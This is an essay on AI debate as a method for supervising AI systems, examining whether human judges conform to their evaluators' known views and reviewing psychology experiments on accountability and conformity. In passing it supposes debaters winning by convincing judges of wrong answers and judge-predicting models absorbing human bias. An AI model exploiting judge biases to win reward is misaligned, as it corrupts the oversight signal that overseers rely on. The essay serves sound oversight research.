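# How judges of AI debates conform to the known views of those who evaluate them

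## Debates on value questions and the people their judges answer to

Debate is a method for training and supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or another AI model, picks the winner. The winning side receives a reward that shapes how the systems answer in future. A human judge usually works for a research team that sets the task, and someone reviews the verdicts, pays for them and decides whether to ask the judge back. These people are the judge's evaluators. A judge who knows or guesses the evaluators' view may conform, moving the verdict towards that view because the evaluators hold it. Psychologists have long studied conformity in people who must justify their opinions to others. They use the term "acceptability heuristic" for its low-effort form, in which people adopt the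 audience's known position instead of working through the question.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method to address a limit of training on human feedback. Someone who cannot do a backflip can still recognize a good one, and so can reward a robot for learning it. But a person who reads a long technical answer may miss a flaw in it and reward the answer anyway. A second AI system rewarded for finding flaws could point it out.

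In the simplest version of debate, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won, following a plain instruction such as to choose the agent that "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and training pushes each system to raise its own chance of winning. After training, the system can give its opening answer without running the debate.

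"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to follow each point as it comes up, and needs no prior knowledge of passports.

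Irving and colleagues base their debate proposal on one claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, both systems do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Whether it is true depends heavily on the judge, because a system earns its reward by convincing the judge, even if it is wrong.

In 2018 no AI system could hold an argument in ordinary language, so the first test of debate used images of handwritten digits, judged by an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With pixels picked at random, the classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time; when two opposing programs picked the pixels, the right answer won 88.9% of the time. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a capable language model by debate on mathematics problems. The model played both parts, offering a solution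 and attacking it, and a weaker model judged each exchange eight times. Apart from some penalties for format and length, each side's reward was its share of the votes, so if six of the eight votes went to the solution, its side received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Human verdicts are far more expensive, so under the 2018 proposal people judge only some debates. A model learns to predict their verdicts and then decides most of the rest. To check the model, Irving and colleagues would show the same debate to it and to a person and compare the verdicts. This check measures how well the model copies the person, so a model that had also copied the person's bias would do very well on it. A habit shared by a few dozen paid judges could therefore decide many more debates than those judges ever read.

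### Questions with no answer key

A value question is about what is good, right or wise, and has no agreed answer. For example, two AI systems might debate whether scarce hospital beds should go to younger patients first. One argues yes, because a younger patient usually stands to gain more years of life and has had fewer so far. The other argues no, because every patient has an equal claim to care and age is a crude guide to who will benefit. A paid judge reads the exchange and must name a winner. Nobody has told the judge to vote yes, but the judge suspects from a remark at the briefing that the research team favours that answer.

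Parts of this dispute are factual. Hospital records can show how survival varies with age, so a debater who misstates the figures can be caught. But the two sides could agree on every figure and still disagree about how to weigh years of life against equal treatment.

Suppose instead that the debate was about whether a certain drug shortens hospital stays, and that the judge leaned the same way for the same reason. If the team's hunch was wrong, a clinical trial might later expose both its error and the judge's. Researchers who study debate routinely rely on this kind of check. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because they could compare the judge's votes with the correct answers, although they list "subjective value judgments" among the tasks that lack such answers and need debate most. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming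 and logic puzzles, and they treat transfer to harder-to-verify domains as an open hypothesis. The human judges in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, decided between true and false statements about scientific and technological developments. Much of the same group had tried subjective questions a year earlier, with an AI model as judge, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), but that design gave them no way to measure the judge's accuracy.

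In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the researcher Amanda Askell point out that debate is meant for problems with no other source of truth, since one would train directly on such a source if it existed. As a result, they write, nobody can measure whether a debate on such a problem reached the right answer. They advise starting with questions whose answers the experimenters know, and they expect the problem to get harder as the questions become more value-laden.

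Researchers can partly check a judge by testing whether irrelevant details change the verdict. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which researchers sent about 5,000 résumés to employers and varied only whether the applicant's name sounded White or African American. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the name. Similarly, the verdict in the hospital debate should not change when the two systems swap speaking order, or when an example patient gets a different surname. These tests can detect inconsistent judges, but they would miss a judge who sides with the research team every time, because that judge is consistent.

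Conformity defeats the purpose of a debate even if the value question has no right answer, because the judge is there to show what a person concludes after hearing both sides. If the verdict reports the research team's opinion instead, the debate has contributed nothing. The research agenda *Cognitive Science*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids the question of whether a right answer exists by assuming that the outputs people rate have a true quality that is "in-theory knowable". That assumption is reasonable for computer code but contestable for hospital beds. Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to last even among people with unlimited knowledge and time to think. A 2026 workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, asks what human feedback signals actually measure. In the hospital case, it is unclear whether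 the verdict measures the judge's own conclusion or the team's opinion.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues thought it easy to doubt that debate would work on complex moral questions, and wondered whether arguments could move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong to begin with. The hospital judge presents a different problem, because this judge may find the case for "no" entirely convincing and still vote "yes".

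### Who the judge answers to

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgment to someone, with consequences. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules, and with what consequences for passing or failing. The hospital judge answers to the research team for a verdict and perhaps a written reason, under the task instructions, with pay and future work at stake.

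Tetlock and Mellers argue that the effects of accountability depend on its form. An analyst's superiors may have well-known views or unknown ones. They may tolerate dissent or punish it, and they may care about how the analyst reasoned or only about the conclusion. Any of these differences can change what people say they think or how they actually think. Accountability can improve judgment or impair it. In some experiments it made people's probability estimates better calibrated and led them to take contrary evidence more seriously; in others it made them defensive or more easily distracted by weak evidence. Removing accountability from debate judging would be a poor response to conformity, since a judge who answers to nobody has little reason to read the debate carefully.

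The same chapter distinguishes outcome accountability, which rewards people for turning out to be right, from process accountability, which rewards them for reasoning well. Outcome accountability is unavailable on value questions because evaluators have no true outcome to check against. They can still assess process, such as whether the judge read the whole debate and dealt with the best argument on the losing side. But this takes much longer than scoring whether the judge agrees with the evaluators' own answer, and evaluators can easily mistake that agreement for a true outcome.

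Research staff are the evaluators a debate judge is most likely to have in mind. Carro and colleagues recruited their human judges through Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, and admitted only people with an approval rate of 95%. On Prolific, the researcher reviews each submission and decides whether the participant is "approved and paid, rejected and penalised". According to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*, participants who collect too many rejections are removed from the platform. The company also tells researchers to keep rejections to a minimum and generally to approve people who finish the study and provide data. Under these rules, a judge who votes no on hospital beds risks very little, but the judge has to guess at the risk and may overestimate it.

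When a developer hires an outside contractor to do the judging, the contractor's quality team may sit between the judges and the researchers, scoring a sample of verdicts and dropping judges with low scores. The team may have no opinion about hospital beds, but it has a client to satisfy, so a judge may be trying to guess what the team thinks the client wants.

Fellow judges can be evaluators too. Irving and Askell imagine a project with thousands or tens of thousands of participants who judge each other's reasoning, with the better judges getting more weight or a supervisory role. The 2018 proposal suggests finding the better judges by comparing them with stronger signals, such as majority vote. If majority vote is the signal, a judge who is often in the minority loses influence, however good the minority's reasons are.

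The public is the most distant audience, since it neither pays the judge nor reviews individual verdicts. An anonymous online participant can probably ignore it, but a doctor on a named panel cannot. If the doctor thinks that the research team favours a yes verdict and that most patients would be appalled by one, it is hard to predict which pressure will be stronger.

AISI lists several ways human judgments go systematically wrong, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots. A judge carries faults like these from one job to the next, but conformity depends on both the judge and the evaluator. The same person might vote yes for one team and no for another on an identical transcript. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision. The hospital judge faces two of them,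 "biased and context-sensitive judgement" and "plural and contested values".

### What looks like conformity and is not

If the judge votes yes, as the research team would have done, that agreement is weak evidence of conformity, because the judge may have found the case for yes stronger. Even if contact with the team influenced the vote, there are three explanations that are innocent or at least different from conformity.

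The judge may have changed their view because they learned something. For example, a team member who has run an intensive care ward might explain that older patients often spend weeks on a ventilator without recovering, and it is sensible to take that into account. A judge who has learned in this way can explain the reason to someone else, and would keep the new view even if the team had no power over pay or future work. On factual matters, an informed person's opinion is evidence even without reasons, because that person has probably seen the data. Such an opinion is weaker evidence on value questions. Years on a ward teach a doctor who tends to survive, but it is far from obvious that they also teach how to weigh a young life against an old one.

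The second possibility is that the judge is following a rule. The team may tell every judge to favour whichever policy saves the most years of life. "Yes" could well be the correct verdict under that instruction, even from a judge who thinks the rule unjust. Tetlock and Mellers describe the same tension in intelligence work, where analysts should not flatter politicians but should meet their legitimate needs. A legitimate task definition is stated openly and is the same for every judge, unlike a preference that a judge has picked up from a remark at a briefing. Even an open rule has a drawback, because it turns much of the value question into a factual one. The verdict then shows which policy fits the rule, but not whether the rule is right.

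Finally, the team may have hired judges who already agreed with it, or kept on the ones who did. This selection makes the tally lean towards yes even though every judge is sincere and no individual verdict changes. Irving and Askell are willing to remove people who give poor data, but they warn that any filter for good judges needs careful scrutiny in case it biases the choice of judges. Researchers can test a filter against known answers only when the questions are factual. On value questions, a filter that picks out careful thinkers may be hard to tell from one that picks out like-minded ones.

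The explanations come apart when one asks what the judge would have done in other circumstances:

| Why the judge votes yes | Did the judge favour yes before the job? | Would the verdict change if the team seemed to favour no? | Would the judge still vote yes if the team could never see the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Not necessarily | Often | Often not, unless the judge has come to believe it |
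| Learning | No | Only if the team also offered good grounds for no | Yes |
| Rule-following | Not necessarily | No, as long as the rule stayed the same | Yes, if the judge still accepts the task as set |
| Selection | Yes | No | Yes |

In practice, selection and conformity mix. If judges hear that people who vote no are not invited back, they have a reason to conform. But the two problems need different remedies. Hiding the team's opinion from the judges would weaken conformity but would not change a one-sided hiring policy. A more varied panel would correct the hiring, but its members could still all vote with the team. Researchers cannot tell from a single verdict which remedy a project needs. They have to compare judges who differ in what they believe about the team but are otherwise alike.

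## The acceptability heuristic and the experiments behind it

Psychologists ran comparisons of this kind in the 1980s, using students instead of judges and political opinions instead of verdicts. They told some students to expect a conversation with a liberal and others to expect one with a conservative, then asked both groups for their opinions. The students' answers shifted towards the views of the person they expected to meet. But in the larger of the two main experiments, the answers shifted only if the students had time to think first. The researchers had not expected this result, and it matters a good deal for debate.

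### Known views, unknown views and earlier commitments

Philip Tetlock described the acceptability heuristic in a 1985 essay, *Accountability: The Neglected Social Context of Judgment and Choice*. Psychologists of the time studied judgment mainly by giving people problems to solve alone in a laboratory. Tetlock thought this ignored that, in almost every real decision, the person making it may have to explain it to someone. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of the essay, Tetlock wanted psychologists to see the decision-maker as a kind of politician, who needs to keep the approval of the people they answer to.

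Tetlock also assumed that people avoid mental effort when they can. The heuristic follows from these two assumptions. Someone who wants approval, dislikes mental effort and knows what the audience thinks can get approval with little thought by agreeing.

This option is unavailable when the audience's views are unknown, because the person cannot tell which answer will please. Objections could come from any side, so it makes sense to anticipate them. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism. In the hospital debate, a judge who didn't know the evaluators' views would consider how a believer in equal treatment would object to a yes vote, and how a doctor who wants to save the most years of life would object to a no vote.

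People who have already taken a position put most of their effort into finding reasons why they were right, because giving it up would look weak. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, call this defensive bolstering. A judge who has told colleagues that age should never count might spend the whole debate collecting arguments for that view.

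Tetlock's model was attractive because it could explain findings that seemed to contradict each other by what people knew about their audience and whether they had something to defend. Negotiators who had to report back to their own side found it harder to compromise, presumably because their side liked toughness. Yet people who expected to justify their reading of the evidence in a murder trial relied less on first impressions, provided they knew this before seeing the evidence. Decision-makers with insecure jobs and a sceptical board were especially likely to put more money into a failing policy.

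Tetlock and colleagues point out that people who don't know their audience's views may guess at them and shift towards the guess, while also preparing for objections. Many debate judges are probably in this position. The hospital judge, for example, has only a remark at a briefing to go on, much less than the students who knew their audience's views had.

### The experiments of 1983 and 1989

The 1985 essay drew on an experiment Tetlock had published two years earlier, *Accountability and Complexity of Thought*. Some participants expected to justify their opinions to a person with known liberal or conservative views, and others to a person whose views they did not know. Psych Safety reports that participants who knew the person's views shifted their stated positions towards those views, and their thinking was no more complex than usual. The others did not shift, but they thought about the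 issues in more complex ways.

In 1989, Tetlock and colleagues tested the whole model on 325 students. They asked the students about four policies: affirmative action quotas, tuition charges at the University of California, the death penalty, and a nuclear freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop making and deploying new nuclear weapons. People disagree about these policies partly over facts, such as whether executions deter murder, but largely over values.

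The researchers promised one group of students complete confidentiality and said that another institution would analyse the answers. They told a second group to expect a taped conversation in which they would have to explain and justify their opinions to another participant, but didn't reveal that person's views. The remaining students expected the same conversation, some with a consistent liberal, who supported affirmative action and the freeze and opposed the death penalty and tuition, and others with a consistent conservative, who held the opposite opinions. All the students who expected a conversation also had to sign their names.

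Half of the students in each group spent five minutes writing their thoughts on the issues and then rated the policies. The other half rated the policies first and wrote afterwards. Everyone learned about the audience before starting either task, and those who expected a conversation knew their partner would see the ratings.

The ratings used seven-point scales from unfair to fair, foolish to wise and bad to good, which the researchers combined into one score, with higher numbers meaning a more liberal attitude. They also scored the written thoughts for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of an issue a person distinguishes and how far the person connects them. A student who called the death penalty barbaric and could not see why anyone disagreed got 1 out of 7. Another, who was disgusted by some crimes but worried about executing an innocent person, got 3. To get 5, a student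 had to connect such considerations, for instance by supporting executions only for vicious crimes and only when guilt was certain, and nobody scored 7. One of the two scorers did not know the hypotheses or which group a text came from, and that person's score was used when the two disagreed.

| Expected audience | Attitude, thoughts written first | Attitude, attitude stated first | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, attitude stated first |
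|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.64 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Views unknown | 4.68 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| Liberal | 5.49 | 4.71 | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| Conservative | 4.37 | 4.67 | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Among students who wrote their thoughts first, those expecting a liberal audience were 0.69 points more liberal than those with no audience, and those expecting a conservative audience were 0.43 points more conservative. Both differences were statistically significant. The test results imply shifts of roughly three-quarters and three-fifths of a standard deviation, which are large for a paragraph about a stranger. The conservative shift may have been smaller because most of the students were liberal, which Tetlock and colleagues suspect made them reluctant to please a conservative.

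The partner had almost no power over these students. No pay or future work was at stake, only a conversation with someone they might never see again. Evaluators who can reject a judge's work have more power over the judge. But defending an opinion face to face is more uncomfortable than submitting an online form. Students who expected the conversation reported being more nervous than the others (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), although they also reported having more fun.

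Even the students who expected a conservative stayed on the liberal side of the midpoint on average. They softened their opinions but mostly did not reverse them. A debate judge has to choose a winner, so a shift of this size would change only the verdicts of judges who were already close to undecided.

Students who expected an unknown audience and wrote first had about the same attitudes as students with no audience, so they did not move to the middle of the scale to avoid an argument, which the researchers had thought possible. Their thoughts were more complex than those of any other group, significantly so on three of the four issues and in the same direction on tuition. But their score of 2.05 is still low, below that of the student who was of two minds about the death penalty. Preemptive self-criticism made these students somewhat less one-sided, but calling the result careful deliberation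 would be a stretch.

The prediction about defensive bolstering also held up, with one qualification. Among students who stated their attitudes first, those with an audience then wrote simpler thoughts than those without one. When there was no audience, the order of writing and rating did not affect complexity. Taking a position therefore made people rigid only when they expected to defend it.

### A shortcut or a product of thought

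Surprisingly, the partner's politics had almost no effect on the attitudes of the students who rated the policies first. Those expecting a liberal averaged 4.71 and those expecting a conservative 4.67, a gap of 0.04 points that was far from significant. Among the students who wrote first, the gap was 1.12. The students who rated first knew who their partner was, had not yet committed themselves to anything, and had no time set aside to think, all of which should have favored a quick way of pleasing the partner.

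Before they ran the experiment, Tetlock and colleagues had considered two explanations of conformity. The first, which the word "heuristic" suggests, is that agreeing with an audience is such a well-practised habit that people do it almost automatically. If so, they should conform whether or not they have had time to think. The second is that people prepare for the conversation by imagining how their partner thinks. The partner's arguments then come to mind more easily, and people draw on them when working out their own views. This takes time, so conformity should occur mainly when people write down their thoughts before they answer.

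The results favour the second explanation. The students' written thoughts also changed with the audience. Among students who wrote before rating their attitudes, those expecting a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue, while those expecting a conservative listed 1.49 and 0.93. When the researchers adjusted for these numbers, the audience's effect on attitudes became smaller but did not disappear, and it no longer depended significantly on whether students wrote or rated first. They concluded that attitudes shifted in this study largely because students tried to understand their partner's politics and fit them into their own views.

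This conclusion conflicts with the paper's own abstract, which describes conformity as a "low-effort acceptability heuristic" and cites the experiment as support for that description. The students who wrote first shifted towards their audience's views, as predicted, but apparently for a different reason.

The personality tests weakly support the same conclusion. If people conform to win approval, the socially anxious should conform most. Tetlock and colleagues expected this, but they found almost no relationship between social anxiety and how far students shifted. They had only about 40 students in each group, however, and they thought a proper test would need a study designed around personality.

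There is also some evidence for low effort. In Tetlock's 1983 experiment, people who resisted their audience thought about the issues in more complex ways than people who went along with it. In the 1989 experiment, this was true of students facing a liberal but not of those facing a conservative. Even the result for the liberal audience is hard to interpret, because many of the students who agreed with the liberal must have been liberals already. They had no objection to overcome, so they had less to write about.

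The statistical adjustment does not settle the matter either, because the researchers counted the students' thoughts but did not control them. A student might have decided immediately to agree with the liberal and then listed liberal thoughts to prepare for the conversation. The thoughts would then be a result of conformity, but adjusting for them would still make the effect look smaller. The students who rated first may also not have had time to picture the meeting, and five minutes of waiting might have made them conform even without any thought about politics.

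A better test would prompt only some people to take the audience's perspective, as *The effects of perspective taking primes on the social tuning* (2023) did in experiments on views about gender and race. In one experiment, participants knew that their interaction partner expected them to be prejudiced. Those prompted to take another's perspective moved their stated views towards the egalitarian opinions they attributed to the experimenter. This supports the idea that imagining someone's point of view can cause conformity. But the prompt had no such effect when the partner was egalitarian and expected the same of them. It also did not change anyone's implicit attitudes, so it is unclear whether people's beliefs had changed or only their answers.

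Both explanations may be partly right. A person in a hurry with no opinion may well adopt the evaluator's view because it is easy, while someone who cares about the issue reaches the same view by thinking it through. The term "acceptability heuristic" fits only the first person.

### The judge who has just read a debate

The 1989 experiment gives some reason to doubt that debate protects against conformity. If conformity were only a shortcut, a long exchange of arguments would reduce it by giving the judge plenty to think about. But the students who conformed in that experiment were the ones who wrote first, and they had time to consider the issue with a particular audience in mind. A judge who has read a debate while knowing the team's opinion is in the same position.

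Debate might even make conformity easier. The students had to come up with their partner's arguments themselves, but the hospital judge gets the case for yes from a system trained to be convincing. If the judge reads the transcript while wondering how the team would see it, the points for yes may seem weightier and be easier to remember, and by the end the judge may sincerely feel that yes won. The judge could then give a good written reason, with details from the transcript, and an evaluator who checks whether judges have read carefully would find nothing wrong.

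This inference from students to judges might fail for three reasons. First, the transcript contains the best case for no, which the judge will find hard to avoid, whereas the students listed only two or three thoughts for or against each policy and nobody put the other side to them. Second, the students had to say what they thought of a policy, while the judge has to say who argued better, and someone can oppose a policy and still admit that its defender won. Finally, the students were preparing for a conversation, which gave them a good reason to imagine what the other person thought, and an online judge who expects no conversation may not bother.

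Researchers could test the two explanations by varying when judges learn the team's opinion. Suppose some judges learn it before they read the debate, and others only afterwards, just before they vote. If conformity is a shortcut, both groups should shift by about the same amount, since both know what the team wants when they vote. If it works by changing how judges think about the arguments, those who learn late should shift less, because they read the debate without the team's view in mind. Tetlock and colleagues could not make this comparison because all of their students learned about the audience at the start.

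The students who answered quickly did not conform, but if they expected to defend their answers, the thoughts they wrote afterwards were simpler. A judge who commits to yes on the first page may likewise think about the rest of the debate in simpler terms, so the finding does not mean that judges should vote before they have had time to think.

In his 1985 essay, Tetlock recommends further research on "multiple advocacy", a form of debate proposed by Alexander George in which leaders make a decision after hearing advocates from different parts of their organization argue. George thought it crucial that nobody know the leaders' views in advance, so he evidently did not expect balanced argument to be enough by itself. Whether research teams can keep their views from judges is a separate problem.

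### How much weight the evidence can bear

Accountability has been a popular research subject since the 1980s, but much of the research is about other effects. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes the biases worse. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not help judgment. He said it helps when people respect their audience, do not know its views and have no earlier position to defend. The hospital judge may respect the research team but suspects what it thinks, and so does not meet the second condition.

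Tetlock helped to write both the model and the review, so the review is not an independent check on the model. The field was small for a long time. Hall (2015) cites a 1998 count that found fewer than 50 references on accountability, about half of them from five researchers and their colleagues.

Public administration researchers Aleksovska and colleagues (2019) published a later and much larger review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They searched five databases for work up to 2016 and included 211 articles reporting 266 experiments. They found many good effects of accountability on individual decisions and behaviour, but they caution that the findings do not always carry over to public administration.

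The 266 experiments cover all kinds of accountability, including police body cameras, bribery games and students' marks. Only some gave people an audience with known views, so the total is weak evidence about conformity. The 1983 and 1989 experiments are both on the list, as are studies of how auditors respond to the preferences of a partner or reviewer. The method of counting is also crude. For each effect, Aleksovska and colleagues scored a study 1 if the effect was positive, 0 if there was none and -1 if it was negative, then averaged the scores. Two positive results and one null result average 0.67, regardless of the size of the effects or the number of participants. The average also cannot correct for experiments that went unpublished because they found no effect.

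Most of the participants were not much like professional judges. Schillemans and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, cite the 2019 review's figures that about 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% of it used students. In their own experiment, they gave professional regulators and students a case with incomplete and conflicting information. Accountability made the regulators take longer, remember the facts better and give less undue weight to what they had read last. The regulators also judged more accurately than the students. But the design followed Tetlock's work on first impressions, and it did not test whether regulators side with an audience whose opinion they know.

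An earlier experiment with working managers comes closer. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) simulated a meeting at which managers judge advertisements. The managers gave private opinions of 12 ads, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Those who had to justify their predictions gave more weight to the kind of evidence that their own part of the business preferred. In an advertising agency, for instance, account managers answer to bosses who like numbers, and creative staff answer to bosses who trust personal judgment. No boss had told these managers which ads to favour, but they seem to have picked up a view of what counts as a good reason, and it affected their conclusions. A debate judge evaluated by a team known to like statistics could similarly give statistics more weight, without knowing which answer the team prefers.

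In *Accountability for consequential decisions*, Pennington and Schlenker (1999) put students in a position more like a judge's. The students believed they were deciding a real case of cheating before a student honour court, and some recommended harsher punishment when they expected to explain their decisions. How severely to punish someone is a value question, so expecting to explain a decision can evidently affect verdicts on such questions, even when the judge thinks someone else will bear the consequences.

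No preregistered replication of the known-audience shift appears to exist. Preregistration means that researchers commit to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to present a lucky result as a prediction. The 1989 experiment can be seen as a replication of the 1983 one, but Tetlock led both, and the shift reappeared only among the students who wrote first. Each group had about 40 people, so the exact size of that shift is uncertain. The role of thinking time is also uncertain, because the evidence for it comes from this experiment alone.

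The closest preregistered work, *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (2025), is about sharing news. Participants imagined posting news on Facebook to an audience that shared or opposed their politics, and the audience affected which stories they said they would share. But the conformity that matters for debate is changing one's answer to a question, and people can choose stories to suit an audience without doing that.

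The only close attempt to repeat any part of the 1980s experiments seems to be an undergraduate thesis, Ploger's *The Effect of Accountability on Dialectical and Elaborative Complexity* (2018). Ploger asked 185 students about abortion, immigration, climate change and gun ownership. Half expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they did not know. Under Tetlock's model, these students should have thought in more complex ways than the rest, but Ploger found no significant difference. The thesis had about twice as many students per group as the 1989 experiment, so it had a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. The result is a reason for caution about preemptive self-criticism, but one unpublished thesis cannot overturn the earlier finding, and this one did not test conformity to known views.

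Ploger found that students who expected to explain themselves were more likely to drop out. This complicates the comparison, because those who stayed may have been unusually confident or fond of argument. Similar dropouts from a panel of debate judges would also skew who remains.

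## Whether conformity changes the belief or only the stated verdict

A hospital judge might find the no side more convincing but vote yes to please the research team. The team could then recover the judge's real opinion by asking again in secret. But if the team's view had led the judge to believe that the yes side won, the judge would vote yes again in secret and sincerely deny having conformed.

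Kelman (1953), in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction*, observed that some people conform outwardly to their group's norms without accepting them. Psychologists at the time knew very little about how conformity relates to changes in attitude. One way to test whether someone's attitude has changed is to ask them again in private. If they return to their original opinion, they had probably changed only their stated answer, but if they keep the new one, they may have come to believe it.

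### Opinions that return when the audience goes away

In two papers from 1973 and 1976, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues applied this test to people who expected a discussion with someone who disagreed with them. Before the discussion, people who had little at stake in the issue tended to move towards the other person's position. When the researchers told them the discussion was cancelled, their opinions went back to where they had been. Cialdini and colleagues thought the shifts were tactical, because people wanted to seem flexible and broad-minded to their partner and a moderate opinion is easy to defend.

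Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) pooled these experiments with others in which people learned that someone was about to argue against their opinion. The table gives the average effect of this warning in standard deviations. A positive number means that people moved towards the speaker's position.

| Situation | Average shift | 95% confidence interval | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
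| Waiting to hear the speaker | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 20 |
| Speaker cancelled | 0.08 | −0.09 to 0.25 | 7 |
| Expecting to discuss the issue with a partner | 0.87 | 0.42 to 1.33 | 2 |
| Same two experiments, expecting to answer privately | 0.29 | −0.15 to 0.73 | 2 |
| Listing thoughts before answering | −0.02 | −0.19 to 0.15 | 4 |
| Doing a distracting task before answering | 0.60 | 0.26 to 0.95 | 2 |
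| Issue with high personal stakes | −0.31 | −0.61 to −0.02 | 3 |
| After hearing the speaker | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 | 17 |

On average, the shift almost disappeared once people knew the speaker was not coming. If they had shifted because they learned something about the issue from the speaker's opinion, cancelling the speech should have made no difference. In two of the papers, the researchers also told some people about a speech they themselves would not hear, and these people's opinions did not change significantly.

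The shifts varied between experiments. In two experiments by Hass and Mann, an expert was due to speak on a factual question, and the shifts were very large (1.01 and 1.16). After the talk was cancelled, they fell by about half, to 0.49 and 0.57, though with so few participants even these could be due to chance. Some of the change could reasonably remain, since an expert's opinion is evidence about a fact. In Cialdini's experiments, the initial average shift was small (0.19 in 1973 and about zero in the main 1976 experiment) because each average combines groups that behaved differently. The 1976 participants who cared about the issue moved away from their partner's position, while those who did not care moved closer to it.

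The two experiments with a face-to-face discussion most closely resemble the situation of a judge who must answer to someone. In them, people shifted about three times as much when they expected to talk to their partner as when they expected to answer privately, but with only two experiments the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across all the other experiments, people shifted less in public settings than in private ones. However, only two of those experiments were public, and they differed from the private ones in many other ways, so the comparison within the face-to-face experiments is the better guide.

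These numbers should not be applied directly to debate judges, because most of the participants were waiting for someone to try to change their minds. Wood and Quinn think the participants agreed in advance so they wouldn't feel gullible when the speaker won them over. The hospital judge isn't expecting a speech from the research team. If the judge takes the remark at the briefing as an attempt at persuasion, the effect might even be the opposite, since people who were warned before hearing the speech were less persuaded by it than people who weren't. A doctor with strong views on hospital beds might resent the hint and look harder for faults in the case for yes.

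In the 1989 experiment, students shifted only if they wrote down their thoughts first, but in the pooled experiments, listing thoughts removed the shift and distraction did not. Agreement in the pooled experiments therefore seems to have needed very little thought. The results may differ because people in the pooled experiments always expected a speech against their own opinion, and may have used any time to think for preparing a defence. The 1989 students had less need of a defence because they expected a conversation, often with someone who largely agreed with them.

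If that is right, people who agree after working out the audience's arguments should keep their view longer than people who agree without thinking, because they still have those arguments when the audience leaves. The 1989 experiment cannot confirm this, since none of its groups learned that their conversation had been called off.

### Opinions that stay changed

In "Saying Is Believing" (1978), E. Tory Higgins and William Rholes had students read a description of a man whose behaviour could be interpreted kindly or unkindly. The students then described him in writing to a listener who, they believed, either liked or disliked him, and they slanted their descriptions to suit the listener. When they later recalled what they had originally read and gave their own impression of the man, their recall and their impression had both shifted toward what they had written. Students who expected to write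 a description but never did showed no such shift.

This matters for debate judges who have to give a written reason. The hospital judge who privately favours no might write a paragraph for the research team praising the case for yes. A week later, the judge may remember the debate largely as the paragraph describes it. The students were describing a person rather than judging an argument, but they too turned ambiguous material into a one-sided account for a reader whose opinion they knew.

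*Attitude Change* (Wood, 2000) reviews further evidence that opinions adopted to please someone can last. Lundgren and Prislin gave people different reasons for considering an issue and let them choose which arguments to read. People who wanted to be accurate read arguments on both sides. People who wanted to make a good impression on a partner chose arguments for the partner's position, had thoughts that favoured it, and ended up closer to it. They still held this opinion when they later answered in private. Their thoughts statistically explained at least part of the change, much as participants' thoughts did in the 1989 experiment.

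Wood also describes a study in which Kassin and Kiechel falsely accused people of being negligent while typing on a computer. Some had been typing so fast that they could not be sure they were innocent, and they tended to accept a witness's false report and confess. Over half later said in conversation that they had done it, and over a third made up details. Debate judges are rarely under that sort of pressure. But uncertainty made people in the study susceptible, and a judge deciding a close value question may also be unsure which conclusion was their own.

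Levitan and Verhulst (2015), in *Conformity in Groups*, tested whether conformity on political opinions persists in private. In their first experiment, 46 students answered 30 questions on a computer. Each student then sat with three other people, who were secretly working for the researchers, and everyone answered the same questions aloud. The student always went last. Everyone gave only answers such as "somewhat agree", without reasons. Afterwards the student answered once more alone.

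On questions where the student did not already match the group's average, 57% of answers moved towards the group and 7% moved away. When the students answered alone again minutes later, 58% of the answers that had moved towards the group were still closer to it than at the start, and the other 42% had moved back. Of the answers that had not moved towards the group, only 11% were closer to it than at the start.

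The second experiment asked about abortion, affirmative action, gay rights and immigration, on which many students have firm opinions. Half of the 95 students met the group in person, and half saw the same answers on a screen, supposedly from earlier participants. In person, 53% of answers moved towards the group, against 29% on screen. Both sets of students had the same information about what others thought, so the difference must come from the presence of other people. Students who started further from the group moved more towards it. The correlation was 0.34 in the session, but fell to 0.23 in private straight afterwards and 0.18 in a follow-up questionnaire, which most students answered, usually about a week later.

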